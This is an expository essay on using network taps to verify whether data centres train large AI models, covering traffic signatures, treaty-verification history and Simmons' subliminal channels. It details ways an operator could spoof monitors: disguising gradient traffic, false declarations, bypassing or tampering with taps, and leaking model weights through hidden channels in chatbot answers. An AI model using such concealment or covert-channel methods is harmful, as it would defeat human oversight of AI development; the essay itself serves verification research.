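# Network sensors for monitoring AI training, and how they can be spoofed

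## Training runs, data-centre networks and the inspection problem

Researchers have proposed monitoring a data centre's network to check, from outside, whether it is training a large AI model. An inspector attaches devices to the centre's cables to record how much data moves, when, between which machines and, in some designs, what the data contains. This method does not depend on features inside the AI chips, whose makers and owners the inspector may have no reason to trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed this and other ways of checking AI work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and judged that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

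Governments might want such a check for much the same reason they wanted checks on nuclear arsenals. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival carries on in secret gives up an advantage and may be no safer, so it has little reason to accept a limit unless it can verify that rivals comply. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed that AI laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check compliance.

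### Training and inference

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training sets those numbers. In each training step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, calculates the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error (these corrections are called gradients), and applies the changes. A large run repeats this step on new batches hundreds of thousands of times or more. Inference is the use of a trained model. The model produces its answer to a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters don't change.

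Some modern training includes inference. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to make many attempts at a task, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well.

Training a large model takes many machines because it requires so much computation. A common rule of thumb puts the work in a training run at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip built for AI computation) from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, the training run would take about 9,500 years on one H100 and about three months on 40,000.

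Memory limits make multiple chips necessary even sooner. A standard training recipe keeps around 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient, and running averages that steady the updates. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes about 200 of them just to store this data.

Inference needs less memory than training. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up two terabytes, so a few dozen accelerators can hold a working copy. A company with millions of users may still run inference on many thousands of accelerators, but these are divided among separate copies of the model, each serving its own users. In a training run of the same size, all the accelerators work on a single job and have to stay synchronized.

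### Four ways to split a model

The data that accelerators send each other depends on how engineers divide the work. Four methods are common, and a large training run usually combines several.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and works through different examples. Every copy must make the same update, so the groups combine their gradients at the end of each step in an exchange called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each of K groups sends 2(K − 1)/K times the size of the gradients. For the trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per gradient, that approaches four terabytes per group per step as K grows.

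Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer of the model across several accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of a result, and the group has to combine the parts before the next calculation can start. The accelerators exchange activations, the intermediate values between input and output, several times per layer, so engineers try to keep this traffic on the fastest links they have.

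Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators consecutive layers of the model. Each group passes its activations to the next, and during training the corresponding gradients come back the other way. The volumes are modest. If a layer outputs 16,384 values per token at two bytes each, about 33 kilobytes per token cross each boundary in each direction.

Expert parallelism suits models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Different accelerators hold different experts, so at every expert layer each accelerator sends activations to many others and waits for the results, in a pattern called all-to-all.

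Inference also uses tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism when a model is too big for one accelerator, so heavy traffic inside a group of accelerators is weak evidence of training. The all-reduce of gradients between copies of the model is better evidence, because copies that are answering different users have no gradients to combine. A token of text also takes only a few bytes, while one full set of gradients for the trillion-parameter model takes two terabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference in a proposal for a group of 128 chips whose link to the outside has enough bandwidth for inference tokens but not for training gradients.

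### The network from the chip outwards

The fastest links join accelerators within a server or a rack. NVIDIA's NVLink lets each of the eight H100s in a server send 450 gigabytes a second to the others, and later NVLink designs connect all 72 accelerators in a rack. Google wires its own accelerators, called TPUs, directly to one another across many racks. A pod is a group of accelerators joined by very fast links into one working unit. Tensor-parallel traffic mostly stays on these links.

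Links between racks and between pods run through layers of switches, usually over optical fibre, using technologies such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. A typical network card for an H100 carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, a ninth of what the chip can send over NVLink. Data-parallel and pipeline traffic crosses these links, and so does expert-parallel traffic when the experts do not fit in one pod.

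Storage links connect the accelerators to the machines that hold data. They carry training examples to the accelerators, which adds little traffic if the examples are text. Twenty trillion tokens at four bytes each make 80 terabytes over the entire run, about what one group sends in twenty steps of the gradient exchange. Traffic to storage is burstier. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and running averages that lets the run resume after a failure. For a trillion parameters, each checkpoint sends about a dozen terabytes at once.

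Finally, uplinks connect the data centre to outside networks. They carry users' requests, the model's answers, software updates, staff logins and sometimes whole models being moved to another site. If an operator uses them to join several data centres in one training run, they must also carry gradients or a compressed substitute.

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. Some monitoring designs divide the centre into pods and treat each pod's uplink as a border, so north-south also includes traffic that crosses an uplink without leaving the building.

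Most of the traffic in a training run is east-west, meaning that it stays inside the data centre, so a person who watched only the building's uplinks might see little activity during an enormous run. The uplinks are still worth watching, since a secretly trained model is of limited use to its owner until its weights, or at least its answers, leave the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link for inspection, on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Baker and colleagues also consider taps further in, which would log a random sample of the data passing between racks, between servers or possibly between individual chips.

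### Operator and verifier

Monitoring those cables involves two parties, an operator and a verifier. The operator runs the data centre and must show that it keeps the rules. The verifier checks this without taking the operator's word for it. Research papers often call them the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. The operator may be a company or, under a treaty, a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly.

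Both sides have good reason to distrust each other. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. The training code is nearly as valuable, customers expect their data to stay private, and some of the work may be a state secret. All of this passes over the network in some form, so an operator has to worry that a monitoring device contains hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. To address this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the designs and physically scan the finished devices.

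The verifier works in a data centre where the operator controls the staff and the software. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat would come from well-resourced states, which is a much harder case than a company cutting corners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this kind of verification as the most demanding part of its subject, because the verifier needs enough evidence of compliance while the operator needs to protect its commercial and security secrets.

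Inspectors visiting a data centre can count chips, but a rack training a forbidden model looks just like one serving customers. Testing the operator's public products over the internet misses any model the operator keeps to itself, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

So the verifier needs a specific claim to check. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, the operator declares which models, data and code its chips ran, with supporting details such as intermediate results and how busy the hardware was. The operator would enter this declaration into computers that both sides have secured, rather than hand it to the verifier. A great deal of information can enter these computers, but very little can leave, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

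The same verification system could support different rules, such as requiring regular tests of powerful models for dangerous abilities or halting further development of a model whose risks nobody knows how to manage. In either case, the verifier first has to establish which models, data and code the chips handled. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to hide.

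They also cover only large-scale work, meaning what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. This exempts small projects, such as those run by universities and hobbyists, but it leaves a gap because a dangerous model, once trained, may not need thousands of chips to run.

### Four things the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals, each of which rules out one way of running a large forbidden project. An operator could declare the work but describe it falsely, declare it truthfully although it breaks the rules, leave it undeclared in a data centre the verifier knows about, or leave it undeclared in one the verifier does not know about. These cases cover every possibility, so an operator that passes on all four counts cannot be running such a project.

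| What the verifier must establish | How an operator might cheat | Checks with devices outside the Prover's AI chips, from Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is reported correctly | Declare a permitted training run and carry out a different one | Network taps; running random segments of the declared work again |
| Declared work meets the rules | Describe the work honestly and hope nobody notices a missing approval or prohibited data | Tests of the declared models, data and code on separate, trusted chips |
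| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Leave a large job out of the declaration | Network taps; sensors for power use and other physical signs |
| No hidden data centres exist | Assemble chips at a site the verifier has never heard of | Tracking chips from factory to destruction; tamper-proof servers that refuse forbidden work |

A cheat needs only one way to avoid detection and will pick the easiest, so the chance of catching a large violation is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates, not their average. If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, rule-breaking declarations and undeclared jobs, but only 20% of hidden data centres, it would catch a rational cheat about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could also split a violation between undeclared work in a known data centre and work at a hidden site, keeping each part too small to count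 as large-scale. They suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole violation, for instance at half.

Network sensors are mainly useful for checking whether declarations are accurate and for detecting undeclared work in known data centres. To check a declaration, an analyst compares the recorded traffic with the traffic the declared job should have produced. To detect undeclared work, the analyst looks for traffic that no declared job explains. Determining whether a truthfully declared model is acceptable requires testing the model itself.

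Network taps mostly miss hidden data centres, because nobody has installed taps there. A partial exception is a hidden site that shares a training run with a known one, since the two must exchange data and some of it may pass through a monitored uplink. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues allow for this by defining chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever they are, which brings scattered chips under the rules but still leaves the verifier to find them.

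## What counts as spoofing, and what must hold before a sensor can be believed

Suppose an operator declares that its 100,000 accelerators only serve a chatbot, but secretly uses 40,000 of them to train a new trillion-parameter model. The verifier has network taps on the cables between pods and on the building's uplinks. If the operator did nothing to hide it, the all-reduce traffic between the training pods would reveal the training run. The operator has roughly five ways to prevent this.

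The operator can disguise the traffic. The gradients still cross the tapped cables and the taps log them accurately, but the operator spreads out the bursts or hides them in padding until the volume and rhythm look like those of a busy chatbot. This usually slows training.

It can leave the traffic as it is and give a false declaration. It might say that the chatbot runs on a huge model whose experts sit in different pods, which would explain both the heavy traffic between pods and the 40,000 accelerators that never send a reply to a customer. This lie does not slow the computation, but the verifier can ask to test the huge model.

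It can bypass the taps by running an undocumented fibre between the training pods or by having someone carry out a drive full of weights. It can tamper with a tap or its reports, for instance by sending the verifier an old log from a month when all the pods actually served customers. Or it can hide messages in traffic that the verifier expects to see. For example, a chatbot can give real answers to real customers while small choices in the wording or timing of those answers pass the secret model's weights to an accomplice outside.

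Spoofing means making a sensor's record, or the operator's account of that record, show permitted work when the chips did forbidden work. Bypass fits this definition least well, because every log is accurate but the verifier wrongly believes the logs are complete. Unplugging a tap isn't spoofing, because it leaves a visible gap and the verifier can demand an explanation.

Some cases are hard to classify. An operator with slow cables might choose low-communication training, in which groups of machines synchronise rarely or with compressed data, and the traffic might happen to look innocent. This would mislead the verifier as much as deliberate disguise, so it makes sense to define the five by their effect on the evidence, not by intent. Disguise and hidden messages can also overlap. A workable distinction is that disguised traffic belongs to the forbidden job, while a hidden message is carried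 in traffic that a permitted job would have sent anyway.

Cold War treaties distinguished attacks on a monitoring instrument from attempts to fool it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the parties promised not to interfere directly with each other's monitoring and not to impede it by deliberate concealment. They kept the right to block spying on matters outside the treaty. A data-centre operator will want the same right, but encryption that protects customers' data also stops a network tap from reading the content.

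### What an all-clear depends on

When the taps show only chatbot traffic, the verifier needs five premises to conclude that nobody is training a model. Each kind of attack makes one of them false.

1. All relevant traffic passes a sensor. Bypass defeats this.
2. The sensor reports truly. Tampering defeats this.
3. The traffic reveals the workload, even when the operator would rather it didn't. Disguise defeats this.
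4. The verifier can check the declaration against something besides the operator's word. A false declaration succeeds where it can't.
5. The operator can hide too little in permitted traffic to matter. Hidden messages defeat this if they can carry enough.

An all-clear can be believed only if all five conditions hold. If a verifier is 90% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five hold. An alarm can be believed on fewer conditions. If a tap picks up an unmistakable gradient exchange, it hardly matters that cables elsewhere are untapped, but it matters a great deal whether the verifier could have faked the log.

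A verifier that judges by volume and timing alone depends heavily on the third premise, while one that records the content and reruns the declared work relies instead on the fourth. Cankaya and colleagues take the latter approach, and their device addresses the second and fifth premises. For the first, they assume that someone physically monitors the building, and they leave the rerunning to a separate facility. Their taps cover only the links to the outside, so a secret training run could still happen inside, but the design aims to stop its results from getting out.

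The fourth premise has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material before inspectors check the declared facilities. Unlike uranium, a finished computation leaves little for an inspector to measure unless somebody recorded it at the time.

The fifth premise must specify how much hidden traffic is tolerable, which depends on what the operator wants to send. The secret model's weights take up two terabytes, so leaking them over three months requires a hidden channel of about two megabits a second, or a quarter of that if the operator first compresses them from sixteen bits each to four. The same channel would be useless for joining two halves of an ordinary training run, which exchanges two terabytes of gradients at every step.

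Nuclear inspectors also work with a threshold. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, describes the core purpose of the International Atomic Energy Agency as timely detection when a state diverts "significant quantities" of material. Engineers can estimate what a sensor would miss, but governments have to decide how much of that to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections created openings for espionage. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

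### Sensors on the other side's soil

Instruments nearer the test sites could reduce the uncertainty, but they would have to be on the other side's territory. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked for nearly two decades on how to trust data from such instruments. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, published much of the work.

In his papers, a monitor receives messages from a sensor in a host's territory. The monitor corresponds to the verifier, and the host to the operator. The monitor needs to know that the host has not altered or invented the messages, and the host must be able to read every message to check that it contains only the agreed measurements.

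*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a small example of the scheme. A 48-bit message is padded with 16 zeros and encrypted as a single block. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible blocks, only 2⁴⁸ decrypt to a message ending in 16 zeros, so a host that invents a block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it accepted.

With an ordinary cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that could read messages could also forge them. The monitor would have to withhold the key until each message had gone through, and the host would have to trust the monitor until then. With public-key cryptography, the sensor encrypts with a secret key and the host holds a different key that only decrypts, so the host can inspect each message before passing it on but can't forge one.

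Simmons then found a way to abuse this arrangement. Suppose the cipher secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either. Every measurement now has two valid encrypted forms, and the sensor sends one form to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the block and finds the measurement it expected. The monitor encrypts that measurement both ways, sees which form arrived, and learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operates in the open, yet the host can't detect it without, in effect, breaking the cipher.

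In this first version, each hidden bit took the place of a bit that protected against forgery. If ten of the 16 bits carried a secret, six protective bits would remain, and an invented block would get through one time in 64.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a protocol that the United States considered in 1978. The protocol would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits sent through such a channel might have been very valuable, because they can distinguish 1,024 cases, enough to identify one silo.

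ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes a sealed unit for each site, with sensors to detect a missile and a cryptographic module of Soviet design. The National Security Agency, which had helped to develop the system, thought the leak was possible in theory but easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. The history is somewhat uncertain (one reader suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX), but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

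### The prisoners' problem

Simmons presented the idea to other cryptographers in a 1984 paper, as a story about two accomplices in separate prison cells. They can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this as long as he can read everything, and he hopes to trick one of them into accepting a forged message. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on authenticating their messages, and they hide their escape plan in the authentication.

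The warden stands for the host, and the prisoners for the sensor and the monitor at home. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) calls the story "a ruse" to interest academics in the verification of nuclear treaties, an application that was still classified.

Digital signatures made the channel much larger. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, everyone knows a prime p and a number w, and the signer has a secret key u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number r, computes x = wʳ mod p, and finds the y for which

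m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y, which anyone can check with the signer's public key. Since r is supposed to be random, no value looks suspicious, so Simmons uses the secret message as r. A receiver who knows u recovers it by computing (m − ux)/y (mod p − 1). With toy values of p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, hiding the number 3 in a signature on the message 9 gives x = 10 and y = 5. The receiver computes (9 − 60)/5, which is 3 modulo 22. The signature is valid, and hiding the message no longer reduces protection against forgery.

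Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, applied the method to the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard. By 1998 he estimated that popular signature schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits per signature. He also warned that any redundant information, including the codes that detect transmission errors, might offer a similar opening, and network traffic contains many such fields.

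*Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed an active warden, which mixes its own random numbers into the exchange so that the sender no longer controls the free choices. Desmedt noted that a sender could still signal through the timing or modulation of the line, which needed a separate remedy.

A data centre has the prisoners' problem in both directions. The verifier's tap sends reports out of the operator's building, much as a treaty sensor would, and the operator has to worry that they contain stolen secrets. The operator's traffic also passes the verifier's tap, and in that direction the verifier is the warden. Cankaya and colleagues try to cover both directions with a device that cleans the operator's traffic and re-times the short fingerprints of data sent to the verifier. The operator can watch the line carrying those fingerprints through a passive optical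 splitter.

Evidence of a violation also has to convince outsiders. If the monitor could have forged the record, an accused host can call it a fabrication. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) addresses this by chaining two or more authentication systems, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Every party can read all the data, and a forgery escapes detection only if all the parties collude. Simmons concluded that "a complete technical solution is in hand".

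He reached that conclusion by assuming that a suitable sensor system already existed and that cheats could attack only its data. So his solution protects the record on its way from the sensor to the monitor, which covers part of the second premise. If an operator disguises traffic well enough to fool a tap, the tap's log will still have a valid signature. This matters more for network taps than it did for seismometers, because an operator controls the software, whereas a host has limited control over how an explosion shakes the ground.

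Signing the data has become practical. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the test-ban monitoring network. In 1999, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reported that engineers had signed messages at a station that samples the air for radioactive particles and verified them at a data centre. Protecting the detector is still a research problem. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on finding tampered gamma-ray detectors by testing them against one another.

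## Recognising training from the volume and rhythm of traffic

A network tap can record a lot about traffic without reading its content. Many data centres already keep such records to diagnose faults. Each entry covers one flow, a stream of data from one machine to another, and contains details that encryption does not hide. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual fields: when the flow started, how long it lasted, how much data it carried, which machines sent and received it, and which switches it crossed.

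Volume and timing can reveal specific details about encrypted traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on* (2026) studies an eavesdropper who watches encrypted conversations with AI services and tries to infer which model is answering or what type of prompt the user sent. The eavesdropper trains a classifier on labelled examples to pick the best match from a fixed list. A verifier's task is harder because no list covers everything an operator might run, and the operator may be trying to cause a wrong match.

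### The rhythm of a training run

Large models usually train synchronously, meaning that no copy of the model starts a new step until all the copies have combined their gradients. Meta (2024) described the traffic this produces in its own clusters. The traffic has few distinct flows, which repeat predictably and switch on and off over milliseconds. Each burst is so heavy that network engineers call it an elephant flow.

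@Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk about the Chinese company's training network, compares training traffic with that of general cloud computing. Cloud computing generates millions of small flows, for example under 10 gigabits a second, while each server in training sends a few periodic bursts at speeds such as 400 gigabits a second. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a new data-centre network, calls training traffic deterministic, unlike the random traffic of older workloads.

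Engineers sometimes express the variety of flows as entropy. Slides from the standards body IEEE quote a formula from *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which gives the entropy at each network card as log M, where M is the number of channels that the communication software opens. Eight equally busy channels give 3 bits, while a million equally busy flows would give about 20. Because a training job has so few flows, an analyst could follow them one by one, which would be hopeless with ordinary cloud traffic.

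These engineers wanted to build faster networks, so they compared training with general computing. The comparison that matters to a verifier is with inference.

Jiang and colleagues faced a problem closer to the verifier's. They worked on a platform that rents accelerators to customers for training. The customers keep their set-ups private, so the platform's staff have to diagnose slow runs from outside. The researchers' program, LLMPrism, first puts accelerators that exchange data into the same group. Tensor-parallel traffic inside a server doesn't reach the switches, so the program also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

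The program then uses the pauses between flows to separate training steps. Pauses are much shorter within a step than between steps, so a sudden change in their length marks a boundary. Within each step, pipeline-parallel links carry flows of a single size, while data-parallel links carry a large exchange broken into flows of several sizes. The program corrects some mistakes by applying the rule that if A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same data-parallel exchange.

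LLMPrism found 19 training jobs in one minute of records covering 2,880 accelerators, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the result with the customers. On five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, it used a minute of traffic to identify the type of 100% of links with the correction and 96% without it. In another test, it reconstructed a job's timing to within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

An outsider can reconstruct an undisguised training run in detail without reading any of its data. But LLMPrism assumes that everything on the platform is training, so it would label a chatbot spread across several servers as a training job. The platform's customers also had no reason to hide anything. No published experiment appears to have tested whether network records can distinguish training from inference, let alone when an operator disguises the traffic. Baker and colleagues list analysing tap data as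 an open research problem, even for taps that can read what the accelerators send each other.

### How much traffic the gradients make

Without such an experiment, arithmetic gives a rough idea of how different the two kinds of traffic should be. In a ring all-reduce, the K accelerators that hold the same part of the model, one from each copy, form a ring. Each divides its gradients into K pieces. For K − 1 rounds, each accelerator passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values, until each has the complete sum for one piece. The accelerators then pass these sums around the ring in another K − 1 rounds. Each accelerator sends 1/K of the data per round, so it sends 2(K − 1)/K times the gradient data in total, as mentioned earlier.

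Take a model with 70 billion parameters, and spread each copy over 64 accelerators. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 140 gigabytes, or about 2.2 gigabytes per accelerator. With many copies, the factor 2(K − 1)/K is close to 2, so each accelerator sends

2 × (70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes) / 64 ≈ 4.4 gigabytes per step.

If a training step takes 10 seconds, the gradient exchange averages 3.5 gigabits a second. Serving a chatbot needs only about 3 megabits a second of external traffic per accelerator, roughly a thousandth as much. A sensor on a link that should carry only prompts and answers would therefore easily detect an ordinary gradient exchange.

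The gap is much narrower inside the building. Meta (2026) says that serving frontier models, like training them, depends on fast networks between accelerators. One reason is expert parallelism, which places a model's experts on different accelerators. Suppose a model has 60 expert layers, represents each token by 7,000 values of two bytes, and sends it to eight experts per layer. Sending those values and receiving results of the same size moves about 13 megabytes per token. If each accelerator handles 1,000 tokens a second, it sends around 107 gigabits a second, about 30 times the average for the gradient exchange above.

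If the experts don't all fit in one pod, their traffic shares cables with the gradients. A verifier that looked only for the busiest part of the network could then investigate the chatbot and miss the training run.

Timing is more informative, but only to a sensor that samples quickly. A 400-gigabit network card can send 4.4 gigabytes in about 0.09 seconds, so in the simplest case the link between copies would be busy for less than 1% of each ten-second step. A counter read once a minute would show a nearly idle link, with no sign of the bursts.

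Serving traffic also has a rhythm. If the same expert model generates 20 tokens a second for each user, the accelerators exchange data about 2,400 times a second (20 tokens × 60 layers × 2 directions), and total traffic rises and falls with demand. Training an expert model involves similar exchanges within each step, followed by the gradient exchange.

The most useful clue is probably which machines communicate with each other. When copies of a chatbot serve different users, a map of their traffic should show separate groups of machines, perhaps with a few links to shared storage and to the machines that distribute requests. In data-parallel training, heavy traffic connects the groups at every training step. An operator could still give a false explanation for those links, but the map may help the verifier decide which declarations to test.

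### Turning the signature into a rule

A cloud company can recognise training more easily than an arms-control inspector can, because the company, rather than its customers, controls the network. In 2024, researchers proposed that cloud companies help governments regulate AI, partly by classifying their customers' workloads. The researchers expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, show the communication patterns of the four kinds of parallelism, and exchange little data with the internet.

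Under their proposal, a cloud company would first list which of its rental hardware could train a frontier model. It would then run known jobs on that hardware and use the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they intended to do, and the company would compare their declarations with the classifier's results and investigate unclear cases. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. Earlier classifiers had identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy on a research dataset, but the researchers warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator.

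Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turned this idea into an explicit rule. For each job, the cloud company estimates the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training, and one below all three counts as neither. To catch large runs split into smaller ones, a second procedure adds together a customer's suspicious jobs if they run one after another or exchange a lot of data.

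Seferis and Fist argue that disguising training can only add activity. A customer can send fake internet traffic to make training look like running a chatbot, but the operations and gradient traffic that training needs are still there. This is a good argument against fake traffic, but it is weaker against low-communication training, which reduces the bandwidth used. Seferis and Fist acknowledge experiments that cut communication about 500-fold for small models, and they accept that their method would fail if frontier training needed almost no communication.

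Their rule also avoids missing training runs partly by flagging a lot of ordinary work. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At the H100 speed used earlier, 1,000 accelerators reach that in about 29 days, whether they are training a model or answering customers. For a company with hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the rule could classify most inference as potential training. Seferis and Fist think this is tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training, and inspectors can follow up. But the inspectors would need another way to distinguish training from inference.

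Recognising training is harder when the suspect owns the data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses customers who add noise to their use of hardware or divide work among accounts, companies and clusters. A government running its own data centres can do the same without creating any accounts. Scher and Thiergart assume this kind of adversary when they assess possible signals.

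| Signal | Why it might reveal training | Assessment by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | Copies of a model exchange gradients during training | Could be difficult to spoof if there are well-designed limits and strong security; advances in distributed training may defeat it |
| Traffic within a server | The pattern reflects how engineers have split the model | May not help, because training and inference both split models this way |
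| Direction of traffic | Inference sends activations forwards through the layers; training also sends gradients back | Unclear how easily an operator could spoof it; likely needs custom network equipment |
| Sudden changes on many chips at once | Thousands of chips start a run or save a checkpoint together | Likely spoofable at little cost, for example by adding servers gradually |
| Number of accelerators in a job | Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days | Unlikely to work between states, because one customer can split the job |
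| Difference from a measured baseline | Approved inference has a known pattern, and other work may not match it | More robust than a general classifier, but needs temporary access to the code |

The rule about direction would apply to a model split into a pipeline. The operator would declare that one set of chips holds the early layers and another the later ones, and the network would let data pass only from the first set to the second, which would stop gradients from returning. However, a chatbot has to feed each new token back to the first layer to generate the next one, so it needs a return path. A few bytes per token would be enough, and the rule would depend on limiting the path to that capacity.

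The baseline method seems the most promising way to use traffic patterns, because the verifier doesn't have to recognise training in general. An inspector reads the code of an approved job, confirms that it performs inference, and records the traffic while it runs. Afterwards the verifier checks only that the traffic still matches the recording. The classifier learns from the building, network and software it will monitor, instead of from a laboratory's approximation of them.

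Scher and Thiergart recognise that the inspector has to be sure the code on the screen is the code running on the chips, and must return after every major change. AI companies update their models and serving software often, so the inspector might have to visit often. If the verifier instead accepts a wide range of traffic as normal, the operator can hide training more easily.

### Training that resembles inference

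The signature described so far comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher and Thiergart focus on this stage but note that later agreements may also have to cover inference and post-training, the further training that follows pre-training.

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because the program may spend most of its time generating attempts. The accelerators that generate them run inference, so their traffic should look much like a chatbot's, while other accelerators calculate the updates. If the 70-billion-parameter model is updated every ten minutes instead of every ten seconds, each accelerator that calculates updates still sends 4.4 gigabytes of gradients per update, but its average traffic falls from 3.5 gigabits a second to 58 megabits a second.

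The generating accelerators must also receive the new weights after each update. A copy of the model is 140 gigabytes, split across 64 accelerators, so each receives 2.2 gigabytes, an average of only 29 megabits a second over ten minutes. A verifier would probably miss this by watching volume but might catch it by watching for repeated deliveries, since a company has little reason to replace a public chatbot's weights every ten minutes.

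Another clue is where the generated text goes. In reinforcement learning, most of it stays inside the building, where the training program scores it, while a public chatbot sends its answers to users. But companies also run models for their own staff, and an AI agent can work for hours on a task and send out only a short result, so an operator could plausibly describe a lot of reinforcement learning as internal use. Measurements of real reinforcement-learning traffic would help, especially if researchers compared it with agent traffic.

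Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with relatively little extra training, keeps the regular rhythm but can send far less data. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If these amount to 1% of the model, the gradient exchange in the earlier example shrinks to about 44 megabytes per accelerator per step, or 35 megabits a second.

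Fine-tuning may also fit inside one pod, in which case no gradients cross its uplink and a sensor there would miss it. Training all 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the earlier rule of thumb, which a rack of 72 accelerators at H100 speed could do in about four hours. The same rack would need about 130 years for the trillion-parameter run described earlier, so a run of that size would have to be spread across many pods, and sensors on their uplinks would detect it.

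That reassurance depends on the size of the pod, and some designs join thousands of accelerators directly. A pod of 9,000, again at H100 speed, could complete the trillion-parameter run in a little over a year without sending a gradient through its uplink. To detect that run, the verifier would need sensors on the links inside the pod, which are faster and harder to monitor.

### What it costs to disguise training

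An operator who can't keep gradients off the monitored links might try to hide their rhythm, for example by sending dummy traffic between bursts. This uses spare bandwidth, which a training cluster may have plenty of. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the gradients take up less than 1% of a 400-gigabit link on average.

The operator could also smooth the traffic by sending the gradients more slowly. At 35 gigabits a second, each accelerator's exchange takes one second instead of 0.09. If the accelerators wait for it, a ten-second step becomes about 9% longer. If they can calculate while they send, the delay may be smaller. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a 20% slowdown might be enough to make training look like inference by high-level measures, and they think a state could accept that. Their figure is an estimate, but given the calculation above, it seems reasonable for disguising the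 rhythm of network traffic.

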